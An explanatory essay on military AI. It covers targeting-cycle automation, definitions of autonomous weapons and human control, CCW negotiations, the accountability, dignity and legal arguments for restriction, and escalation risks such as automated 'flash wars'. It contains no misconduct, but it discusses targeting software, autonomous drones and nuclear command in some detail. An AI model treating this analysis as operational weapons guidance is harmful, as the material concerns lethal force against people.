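# Military AI and the case for keeping advanced systems out of weapons and command

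## Where AI sits in armed forces and what keeping it out would mean

Military AI is software that armed forces use to recognise patterns, make predictions or draw up plans, which soldiers and staff officers once did unaided. Much of this work has little to do with weapons, such as forecasting when a truck engine will fail or planning fuel deliveries. Other programs help a force to pick a target and attack it, and some weapons do both without anyone approving the attack. The US Army wants to field a range of systems faster, by fiscal year 2028, from "autonomous fires" to resupply watercraft, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

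Governments have argued for more than a decade about restricting such systems, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 they gave a group of governmental experts two more years and did not decide whether the result will be binding, Anews reported. Agreement is difficult partly because people who speak of keeping AI out of war mean different machines. An old anti-missile gun, a drone that finds and attacks tanks, and a chatbot that advises a general share almost no technology, so a rule against one may not cover the others.

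### The targeting cycle

Military planners divide an attack into steps, which officers together call the kill chain. A common American list has six (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), but five are enough here: finding something, identifying it, deciding whether and how to attack, striking, and assessing the result. Software can take over any one of these steps while people do the rest. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it matters which step. They see little to worry about when software merely follows a vehicle that a person has identified, but much more when software finds the vehicle and a person then follows it.

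To find a howitzer parked under trees, somebody has to notice it in the output of drones, satellites, microphones and radio receivers, which produce more material than analysts can look through. Ukraine pools this material in a system called Delta. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, traces Delta from a digital map that volunteers drew in 2016 to a network that takes in drone video, commercial satellite data, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot.

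A narrow image recogniser can identify the howitzer. Engineers train it on pictures that people have labelled. Given a new frame, it draws a box round a shape and outputs a label with a score, such as "howitzer, 0.87". The score measures how closely the shape resembles the training pictures, not whether the crew has abandoned the gun or whether the people beside it are farmers. Automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS.

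At the deciding step, a decision-support system ranks candidate targets, or proposes a weapon for each, and a person makes the formal decision. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, can instead use intelligence reports, the commander's aim and the rules of engagement at this step to draft several courses of action in prose, with reasons for and against each. The Pentagon moved in this direction in June 2026, when it announced "an interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. (An agent is a program, now usually built on a frontier model, that carries out multi-step tasks.) The tools continuously scan intelligence and operational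 systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon says they do not select or attack targets themselves, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

Most strikes still take several people. A typical Ukrainian or Russian mission with a single first-person-view drone, which its pilot steers through a video link, needs three to six by CSIS's count: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, a payload engineer, and a commander who makes the decisions. Jamming can cut the link, which is the main military reason for wanting a drone that can complete its mission alone. Russia's V2U is the usual example. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but a few pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The more cautious statement seems safer.

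After the strike, somebody has to assess whether the howitzer is destroyed. Software can compare images from before and after, and the result goes back to the start of the targeting cycle. This step gets little attention in the debate, though wrongly concluding that the howitzer is intact can lead to a second strike on a place where rescuers have gathered.

### Narrow systems and frontier models

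The recogniser and the option-drafting model are both called AI, but the difference between them matters for everything that follows. A narrow system, such as the recogniser, has one task with a fixed kind of input and output, so testers know what counts as a mistake. They can show it ten thousand pictures with known answers and count the errors, though the results may not hold once the enemy changes its camouflage or snow falls.

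A frontier model has no fixed list of tasks. The same model can summarise intercepted messages, translate a prisoner's letter, write code and, with access to other software, act on its own conclusions. An officer could use it at nearly every step of the cycle without buying anything new. Its output is also harder to score. Testers can check whether a label is correct, but if the model proposes three plausible courses of action, all three may be defensible or all may rest on the same unstated mistake.

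An autonomous weapon does not need advanced AI. A drone can pick out and attack a vehicle using a small onboard recognition system, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI at all. Lundgren and Wood count landmines among them because an armed mine "selects" whoever steps on it. How intelligent a machine is and how much it does without human approval are separate questions, so a restriction on one may not limit the other.

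### Who decides when a person is present

A weapon system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. US doctrine may be drifting from the first arrangement toward the second. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting principles, which it did not publish. According to NDTV, they describe current practice as "human in the loop" and envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is compatible with the principles because it describes current practice, but it does not rule out a later change.

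Keeping a human "in the loop" does not guarantee very much either. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. The weapon's software may still find and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank those selected and time the shot. An operator who confirms every target the software proposes still satisfies the definition. Whether that operator decided anything depends on what else was on the screen, how long there was to look, and what would have happened after a refusal. A targeting officer who received a hundred recommendations in an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each, including any check for civilians nearby. The officer might do the job well, but approval alone would not show whether they had.

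A supervisor of a ship's defensive gun, with a clear view of the sky and hours of warning, may have more control than the hurried officer, even though the gun fires without human approval. A commander also exercises some control in advance by limiting the area, the duration and the type of target. The Pentagon relies on this kind of control. Its directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify the level or require approval of each attack.

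Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard, *meaningful human control*, under which a person has enough understanding, time and authority to truly decide. The CCW's experts moved partway towards this standard in September 2026, when they affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But they also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as Human Rights Watch reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Losing these is a problem because an operator who cannot predict a weapon's behaviour has little basis for judgment.

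### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most widely shared definition comes from a Pentagon directive, which describes an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch use much the same test. The definition depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. So an operator who sends a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on a target) after one column of tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator sends the same munition to look for any tank of a given model in the valley, the weapon is autonomous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* draws the line in the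 same place, and does not count fire-and-forget bombs, or loitering munitions that wait to hit a target a person has designated, as autonomous.

This test doesn't depend on how advanced the machine is, so it covers landmines, missile interceptors and other weapons that are decades old. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that many existing weapons meet several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their operating mode. Its example is the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar system, a gun that shoots down incoming rounds.

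For years Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition, calling a system autonomous only if it could understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* takes that to imply something close to general AI with a degree of self-awareness. Lundgren and Wood suspect a political purpose, since the definition let Britain declare that it had no autonomous weapons and wanted none. The ministry has since softened the wording.

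Lundgren and Wood's second objection to demanding definitions is less convincing. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states, and "may also" be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood reply that no army could test such a machine well enough to field it lawfully, so the definition settles the debate in favor of a ban before it starts. Their objection holds for a weapon that rewrites its own rules in the field, but the definition doesn't require that ability. A missile that updates its estimate of a target's position also changes its internal states.

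On 4 September 2026, the CCW's experts adopted a text that stays close to the Pentagon's test but adds the condition that the attack results in loss of life. States had disagreed over that condition. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and others argued that "lethal" describes an effect, not a type of weapon, and that the law of armed conflict makes no distinction based on lethality, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The word may also exclude fewer weapons than its supporters hope. Lundgren and Wood point out that an interceptor built to hit only missiles can kill people when the debris lands on a town.

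The effect of defining a weapon as autonomous depends on which rules use the definition. In the United States, the definition triggers extra scrutiny, and Lawfare calls the idea that the directive bans anything a widespread misperception. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. In a treaty, the same definition would determine which weapons are prohibited, so states would have good reason to want one that excludes their own weapons.

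The newest dispute is over whether software alone can count as an autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande of CSIS want the Pentagon to apply the term to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including a program that runs only on a server and commands other weapons. They want more autonomy in the force, with proper review. Their broader definition seems sound. A December 2025 draft by the CCW's experts, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, which could be read to include the server. But Bondar and Mande go too far when they add that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include a program that only recommends targets, and perhaps one that sends shells to the right battery.

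### Four restrictions that people confuse

**A ban on weapons that attack without human control**, which campaigners against "killer robots" seek and the CCW discusses, would stop a drone that selects and attacks a tank on its own. Depending on the drafting, it might also stop an old radar-guided gun. ICRC (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people and limiting others to targets that are military by nature. An incoming shell is such a target, so a gun that shoots it down would be allowed. Software that only advises would also be allowed, unless the treaty required meaningful human control and someone could show that human approval was a formality.

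**A ban on AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons** would cover far fewer systems, with far more at stake in each. It would apply to nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. A narrow ban would forbid a machine to order or carry out a launch. It would not cover the software that classifies a heat signature as a missile, although a leader with only minutes to respond may have nothing else to go on. A wider ban would cover that software too, and would have to define which of the many programs between a satellite and a president count as part of the decision.

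**Keeping frontier models out of targeting and command** differs from both because it depends on the type of AI and applies even where a person makes every decision. It would remove the model that drafts options for a general but keep the radar-guided gun and an autonomous drone with a small recognition model on board. Such a rule needs a boundary for "command" and a threshold for "frontier", which changes every few months. A narrow model that predicts demand for spare parts clearly falls outside the rule, but a frontier model that plans supply is harder to classify, since moving ammunition forward is often the first sign of a decision to attack.

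**A supplier's refusal** covers only its own products, and the customer can look for another firm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. NDTV reports that it fell out with the Pentagon by insisting that the technology is not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The company objected to certain uses while the military continued to use its models in a war. The scope of such a refusal is unclear, because the Pentagon's directive has no category called "fully autonomous". CSIS proposes that the government own the software that coordinates its weapons, to insulate it from "CEO-level decisions".

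The table applies the four restrictions to seven systems.

| System | Ban on weapons without human control | Ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions | No frontier models in targeting or command | Supplier's refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old radar-guided gun firing at incoming shells | Only if the definition is broad and has no exception for defence | No | No | No |
| Drone that finds and attacks its own target | Yes | No | Only if it runs on a frontier model | Only if that firm's model is in it |
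| Image recogniser, with an operator choosing the target | No | No | No | Depends on the contract |
| Target recommender, with a person approving | Only if the approval must be meaningful and is not | No | Only if it uses a frontier model | Depends on the contract |
| Frontier model drafting options for a commander | No | Only if nuclear use is among the options | Yes | Depends on the contract |
| Narrow logistics model | No | No | No | Unlikely |
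| Software that can order a nuclear launch | Outside a treaty on conventional weapons | Yes | Only if it uses a frontier model | Depends on the contract |

Of the systems discussed here, the target recommender escapes the four rules most easily because it fires no weapon, a person approves its output, and developers can build it without a frontier model. Yet it can influence more attacks in a week than an autonomous drone that destroys itself in its first attack. People who worry about machines choosing whom to kill would want a rule that covers target recommenders, but only a weapons ban with a demanding test of human control comes close to covering them in general.

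## Moral and legal arguments for restriction, and the replies

Whether a rule should cover target recommenders as well as weapons depends on what is wrong with letting machines choose targets. Some critics expect the machines to make too many mistakes. Others worry that nobody will be held responsible for those mistakes. Still others hold that a machine should not choose whom to kill even if it never makes a mistake. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) separates objections based on the limits of technology from those that would hold however good the technology became. A treaty rule based only on poor performance loses its justification once performance improves. One way to test an objection is to ask whether it would still apply to a machine that never attacked anyone unlawfully.

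### Who answers for an unlawful killing

The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine registered the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom a court should try instead, and argues as follows:

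- An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly take the blame for the deaths it causes.
- The programmers cannot, if they warned the buyer of the weapon's limits, or if it learned from experience and behaved in ways they could neither predict nor control.
- The commander cannot, because the order to launch did not determine which target the machine chose.
- The machine cannot, because blame implies punishment, and only something that can suffer can undergo punishment.
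- So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the opening premise on moral and practical grounds. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also argues that the laws of war lose their force if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that some accidents are no one's fault, and objects only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to blame. He thinks anti-personnel mines have the same problem.

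He also considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it. He argues that none of these would count as punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that would make us feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. But such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would not reduce the number of people killed.

The usual military reply is that the commander is responsible, as with artillery. An officer who orders long-range shelling accepts that some shells will land off target and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed in 2007. He thinks it fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer is then punished for a choice he or she did not control. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commander's control but not mature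 enough to bear the blame themselves.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use this comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, much like handing a learner the car keys and staying at home. A commander who launches a machine that is not fit to make the decision is negligent in the same way.

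This reply seems right, but it is less convincing for reliable weapons than for unreliable ones. Suppose a weapon has passed every test and the commander uses it as instructed, but on one mission in ten thousand it bombs a surrendering column. Nobody was negligent, and Simpson and Müller accept that there may then be nobody to blame. They compare the case to a bridge that collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. Engineers build to a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability that justifies the cost, and a failure outside it may be nobody's fault. For weapons, they think what matters is whether the tolerance level distributes risk fairly, and they want public authorities to regulate design and manufacture accordingly. But people who drive over a bridge benefit from it, while civilians in an enemy town get nothing from the weapon and have no say in its tolerance level. Simpson and Müller acknowledge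 that philosophers still dispute when one may impose such a risk, but argue that some autonomous weapons would meet a fair standard.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a more direct solution they call a "blank check", in which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would meet Sparrow's worry about fairness to the officer, since the person volunteers, and it might make governments more careful about what they deploy. It might not satisfy the relatives, who would have someone to punish but no one who had decided to kill their son. Criminal courts might not accept the arrangement either. The ICRC notes that it is unsettled whether a person can be criminally liable without knowing how the system would behave once activated.

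A perfect machine would remove most of the problem, because it would commit no war crimes. Sparrow also wants someone to answer for lawful deaths, but a commander who launches a reliable weapon at enemy troops can easily do that. His argument is therefore strongest for machines that are good enough that using them is not reckless, but that could still commit an atrocity. Weapons built on frontier models could easily fall into this group, because those models are hard to test.

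The argument also applies to advisory systems, as Sparrow points out. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire but relies on the label, which may be wrong. The pilot is the obvious person to blame, but had little chance to check the label. An officer who approves a recommended target is in much the same position. A rule that requires human approval may therefore produce a defendant who was not really at fault.

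### Dignity and the choice of whom to kill

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, split the debate into whether machines *can* select targets properly and whether they *should*. For the second question, he assumes that the machine kills only people whom the law allows an enemy to kill. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns 2017) argues that even these people keep their right to dignity, and that respecting it requires a human being to consider whether force is really necessary in the particular case. An autonomous weapon applies a description that somebody wrote earlier with hypothetical people in mind, so nobody considers the actual person. Heyns concludes that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons against people, even if they would save lives overall. Some members of the CCW have taken up his language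 of dignity, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

Heyns compares an autonomous weapon to a mandatory death sentence, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die and the judge cannot consider the individual defendant. He also wants to preserve the possibility of mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler found a crippled Allied bomber, which he could lawfully have shot down, and escorted it to safety. A machine with orders to attack every lawful target would have destroyed the bomber. The example does not fully support his argument, however. Programmers could design a weapon to spare crippled aircraft, and soldiers sometimes use their discretion to kill people whom the rules would have spared.

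The standard reply is that shells and mines don't grasp what killing is either. In a second paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argued that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to convey respect for enemy combatants. A critical response with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this distinction "illusory".

Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a shell makes no choice because the gunner has already chosen the target. On this view, killing by an autonomous weapon is wrong because no person chose the victim, regardless of what the device understands. Mines fail this test too, which opponents of autonomous weapons may readily accept, since many states have banned anti-personnel mines. But much ordinary warfare also fails it. For example, a battery that shells a wood after a report of infantry inside kills people whom nobody has considered individually.

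Heyns requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not before each release of force, so his argument doesn't condemn all artillery. This is sensible, but it makes the argument much less restrictive than the slogan that machines must not make life-and-death decisions. A commander who thinks hard about attacking a particular enemy unit in a particular valley over the next two hours, and then launches a swarm of drones, may have deliberated enough to meet this requirement.

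The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises a different objection in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). He expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can switch between remote control and autonomy. When such a weapon kills someone, only its users will know which mode it was in, so nobody else can tell whether they violated the victim's dignity. Baker concedes that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as with a peeping Tom who never gets caught. But he argues that such a wrong is a strange foundation for the laws of war, which are mostly meant to limit physical suffering. This seems a better objection to an unenforceable treaty than to the moral claim itself.

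Supporters of a ban disagree about how much their case should rest on dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) argues for putting dignity at the centre of the campaign, ahead of the risk to civilians. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, supports a ban but finds that other weapons and technologies also compromise dignity, and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

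The hard case is when respecting dignity would mean more deaths. Suppose a human-controlled attack on a depot would kill ten civilians, an autonomous attack would kill five, and the law would permit either. Heyns would still forbid the autonomous attack. *Robots and Respect* takes the opposite view, that sending machines is compatible with respect for people if sending soldiers would be permissible and the machines would kill fewer civilians. It is hard to see how respect for the five people the autonomous attack would spare could require their deaths. Heyns is more persuasive when both attacks would be expected to kill about the same number of civilians and the only question is how combatants should die.

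Heyns designed the dignity argument to apply even to a perfect machine. Whether it applies to advisory systems depends on how people use them. He accepts judges consulting computers as long as they make the value judgments themselves, and the same standard would allow a system that recommends targets if its user seriously considers each case. An officer with a hundred recommendations in a shift could hardly do so, but the objection there is to the number of approvals rather than to the software.

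### The judgment that the law requires

Three rules of international humanitarian law on attacks are relevant to autonomy. *Distinction* forbids targeting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* requires attackers to take all feasible steps to limit civilian casualties. The legal argument for restriction is that every attack must satisfy all three rules, and that applying them takes judgment about the particular situation, which machines lack. On this argument, a commander who leaves the decision to a machine risks an unlawful attack.

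Distinction is difficult because similar shapes can have very different legal meanings. Heyns notes that a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a police officer or a hunter. Sharkey adds insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry guns. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under ICRC guidelines that Sharkey describes, an act counts as direct participation only if it crosses a threshold of harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side at the expense of the other. An image recogniser can find a rifle, but it cannot determine that intent from the picture.

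Proportionality is even harder for software to judge. Sharkey reports that the roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished an "easy" problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is to choose, say, the munition that would kill the fewest children if an army attacks near a school. Software could plausibly do this, since it only has to minimise an estimate. The hard problem is to decide whether the target justifies an attack near the school. That depends on the target's military value, which changes during a campaign. For example, a vital bridge may become useless within days because the enemy has already crossed it. The legal tests refer to good faith and to what a reasonable commander would do, and Heyns doubts that programmers can translate either into code.

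Frontier models have weakened one part of this objection. Much of the literature assumes that engineers would have to turn legal guidelines into explicit rules. A frontier model can apply a guideline written in ordinary prose to a described situation, so the main obstacle is now checking the answer rather than translating the guideline. *Robots and Respect* argues that AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at the board game Go, had already shown that machines can outperform people without understanding what they do. But Go has a final score, and there is no agreed answer to how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. It's therefore difficult to train a model on such judgments or to show that it makes them better than an officer does.

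The legal argument depends heavily on where a weapon is used. Baker contrasts a crowded city, where an autonomous weapon might never be able to pick out combatants lawfully, with the defence of a ship against incoming aircraft, where it might do so already. Heyns points out that a weapon in an area without civilians complies with the law because a person chose the area. He also expects lawful uses to increase as the technology improves. These points support limits on where, when and against what a weapon may operate better than they support a complete ban. The ICRC's treaty proposal takes roughly this form for weapons that do not target people.

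The legal argument for restriction would lose most of its force if machines made perfect decisions. Sharkey reports that the philosopher Peter Asaro tries to save it by holding that the law of armed conflict presupposes human agents, so even flawless machine decisions would fall short of it. But if the outcomes are beyond reproach, the remaining objection is to who made the decision, which restates the dignity argument in legal terms.

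### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

In the best-known reply to the legal argument, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares machines with human soldiers and expects the machines to behave better in battle, though not perfectly. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait to be shot at before it fires. It can carry better sensors. It can combine information from more sources. It has no fear or anger. It need not force new information to fit what it already expects, a human failing that he thinks contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes.

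His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

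The figures show that the human standard is low, but not that any machine can meet it. Arkin compares real soldiers with a robot that did not yet exist, and he says it is too early to tell whether his research will succeed. The problems he lists as unsolved include three that are nearly the same as his opponents' objections: telling combatants from noncombatants, expressing the law in a form a machine can use, and making clear who is responsible.

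Some of the advantages Arkin claims have little to do with autonomy. Someone operating a robot remotely can also hold fire, because they are not in danger. Arkin could answer that remote operators still make errors and commit abuses, as he notes drone crews have done. But many of the killings he wants to prevent don't come from a loss of self-control. His own list of reasons why people kill civilians in war includes genocide, punishment and military usefulness. He observes that such thinking is alien to AI, which is true but not very reassuring, since a commander who thinks this way can write the target list. Replacing soldiers with weapons that reliably follow instructions also removes the chance that a soldier will refuse an order to fire on a village.

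Arkin's argument makes a good case for advisory systems. Better sensors, faster comparison of sources and a warning that a building may be a clinic would help an officer who still makes the final decision. The legal argument is compatible with such help. It applies when the officer adopts the software's weighing of lives against military advantage without doing his or her own.

### Precision, soldiers' lives and competition

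The humanitarian case against restriction is that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The strongest version, published in IEEE Spectrum, is that if robots can follow humanitarian law better than people, there may be a "moral imperative" to use them. Even Heyns accepts that commanders may have a duty to use technology that improves targeting. The ICRC replies that precision depends on how people use a weapon as well as on its design. An accurate missile will still hit the wrong house if someone aims it there. In 2018 the ICRC also considered the claim of lower civilian risk contentious for lack of evidence, and civilian harm in recent wars has prolonged the dispute. Until the dispute is settled, the humanitarian argument supports research and testing more than deployment. It is strongest against a permanent ban, which would forbid the weapons even if tests later showed that they saved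 lives.

Governments also have a duty to protect their own soldiers. The ICRC does not think this justifies autonomy in general, because remote control also keeps soldiers out of danger. It sees a possible exception for threats such as incoming missiles, which people cannot react to in time. The jamming of remote-controlled drones in Ukraine suggests a wider exception, since the alternative to an autonomous drone there may be sending people closer to the front.

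Neither consideration moves governments as much as the fear of falling behind. The argument from competition has this structure:

- Weapons that attack without waiting for human approval will defeat weapons that wait.
- Rivals will build them whatever anyone else does.
- Defeat by such a rival would be worse than the harm the weapons cause.
- So no state can afford to abstain.

Sparrow, who opposes the weapons, offers one of the clearest defences of the claim about military advantage. He expects air combat to become too fast for human decisions, and he points out that the communications link to a human supervisor is an obvious target for the enemy. He writes that once one country fields weapons that need no supervision, every other will have a powerful incentive to do the same.

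The size of the advantage depends on the task. A second's delay can be fatal when a missile is approaching a ship, but staff planning next week's attack on a supply depot can spend an hour checking what else is in the building and lose very little. The competition argument therefore supports autonomous missile defence much more strongly than machine selection of fixed targets. It is also weaker for frontier models in command, where speed may help but does not make up for a bad plan. Unpredictability reduces the benefit further, because a weapon that may attack the wrong target endangers its owner's plans as well as civilians.

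The assumption about rivals could describe either of two situations. In the first, each of two states would most like to have the weapons alone, would next prefer that neither had them, and would least like its rival to have them alone. Each then does better by building, whatever the other does, and both end up with an outcome they like less than mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives each state a reason to build if there is no agreement, but also a reason to want one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes arms control as resting on this possibility of mutual gain between adversaries. In the second situation, a state that expects to stay ahead may prefer both sides having the weapons to neither having them, and then no agreement will attract it. People who argue from competition often describe the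 first situation but conclude that states won't want an agreement, which follows only in the second.

Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines as evidence that states can give up a useful weapon. It is a real precedent, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, so it shows little about the rivals that matter most here. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison, but they depended on inspection. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument exists for AI, and the owner of Baker's two-mode drone could switch it to autonomous attack a few hours after an inspection.

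Governments' present behaviour gives the competition argument some support. In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules, according to Anews. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Still, a government that refuses to negotiate now might accept a treaty it could verify, and each refusal gives other governments a reason to refuse as well. Fujimoto and Benz think formal limits may be premature and discuss confidence-building measures, under which states share information about their systems without giving any up.

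A state can also adopt some restrictions on its own. It could require that officers have enough time to examine each recommended target when no attack is imminent. It would lose some speed but no weapons. The argument from competition defeats this rule only if the lost time decides wars, which is a much stronger claim than that autonomous weapons are useful.

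## How AI could start or widen a war

A state that decides in seconds has less chance to notice that it has misread its opponent, though the argument from competition treats speed as an advantage. *Escalation* is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and strategists call it inadvertent when no leader intended it. Theories of how AI could cause inadvertent escalation are mostly extrapolated from older crises and accidents. They don't require machines with aims of their own. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026), for example, expressly sets aside AI that escapes human control and examines more mundane risks. Other writers expect the same technology to make war less likely.

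### Less time to decide

Time pressure is an old problem in nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Later, a land-based missile needed about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15, according to *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). The paper quotes a RAND Corporation engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six. Within those minutes, the United States has to detect the launch, check it, reach the president and decide how to respond.

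With an hour to decide, a leader can ask for a second source or call the other side. With ten minutes, the leader can hear a briefing and pick from prepared options. With one minute, the leader is still the human in the loop, but can do little except accept or reject what the software recommends.

AI speeds up the work that comes before a strike. The US Army, for example, would like to get a target's location from a satellite image to an artillery battery in minutes instead of hours. Each side must then expect attacks sooner, which gives it a reason to decide sooner. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described this as an arms race in speed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He recalled that Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, had asked how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines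 made bad decisions but made them faster.

Some Chinese scholars call the possible end point, where combat outpaces human control, a "battlefield singularity". Scharre compares the commanders in such a war to coaches on the sidelines, who can change general instructions but can't intervene in the play. He thinks anything like this is 30 or 40 years away, partly because missiles and aircraft still take time to travel. He estimates that an exchange of missile salvos might last several hours and that even a rapid ground invasion would take days. Cyberattacks are the exception, since some have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. The argument from speed, like the argument from competition, is strongest where seconds or minutes count, as in cyber operations, nuclear warning and missile defence.

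A rushed decision doesn't require an autonomous weapon, however. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history of a "flash war" between the United States and China that ends in a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. The story isn't evidence that this would happen, but it describes a danger that a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove.

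### Machines that react to each other

Two automated forces can also escalate a conflict because of how their rules interact. Suppose each side's software answers any hostile act with one that is 20% stronger. Each rule might look like a reasonable deterrent on its own, but after ten responses the violence would be about six times its original level (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2). If each response were 20% weaker than the act it answered, the violence would fall to about a tenth of its original level.

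The same spiral can happen between people, but more slowly. If a staff takes six hours over each response, ten responses take two and a half days, and somebody will probably notice the pattern. Software that takes 30 seconds per response gets through ten in five minutes. Neither side could have found the problem in testing, because it depends on the other side's rule, which is secret.

Scharre calls the result a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. He warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that a flash war would be far worse. His report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), describes the crash. US regulators first concluded that an automated program had carried out in 20 minutes a large sale that would normally have taken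 several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within milliseconds, reacted to the sale and drove prices down further.

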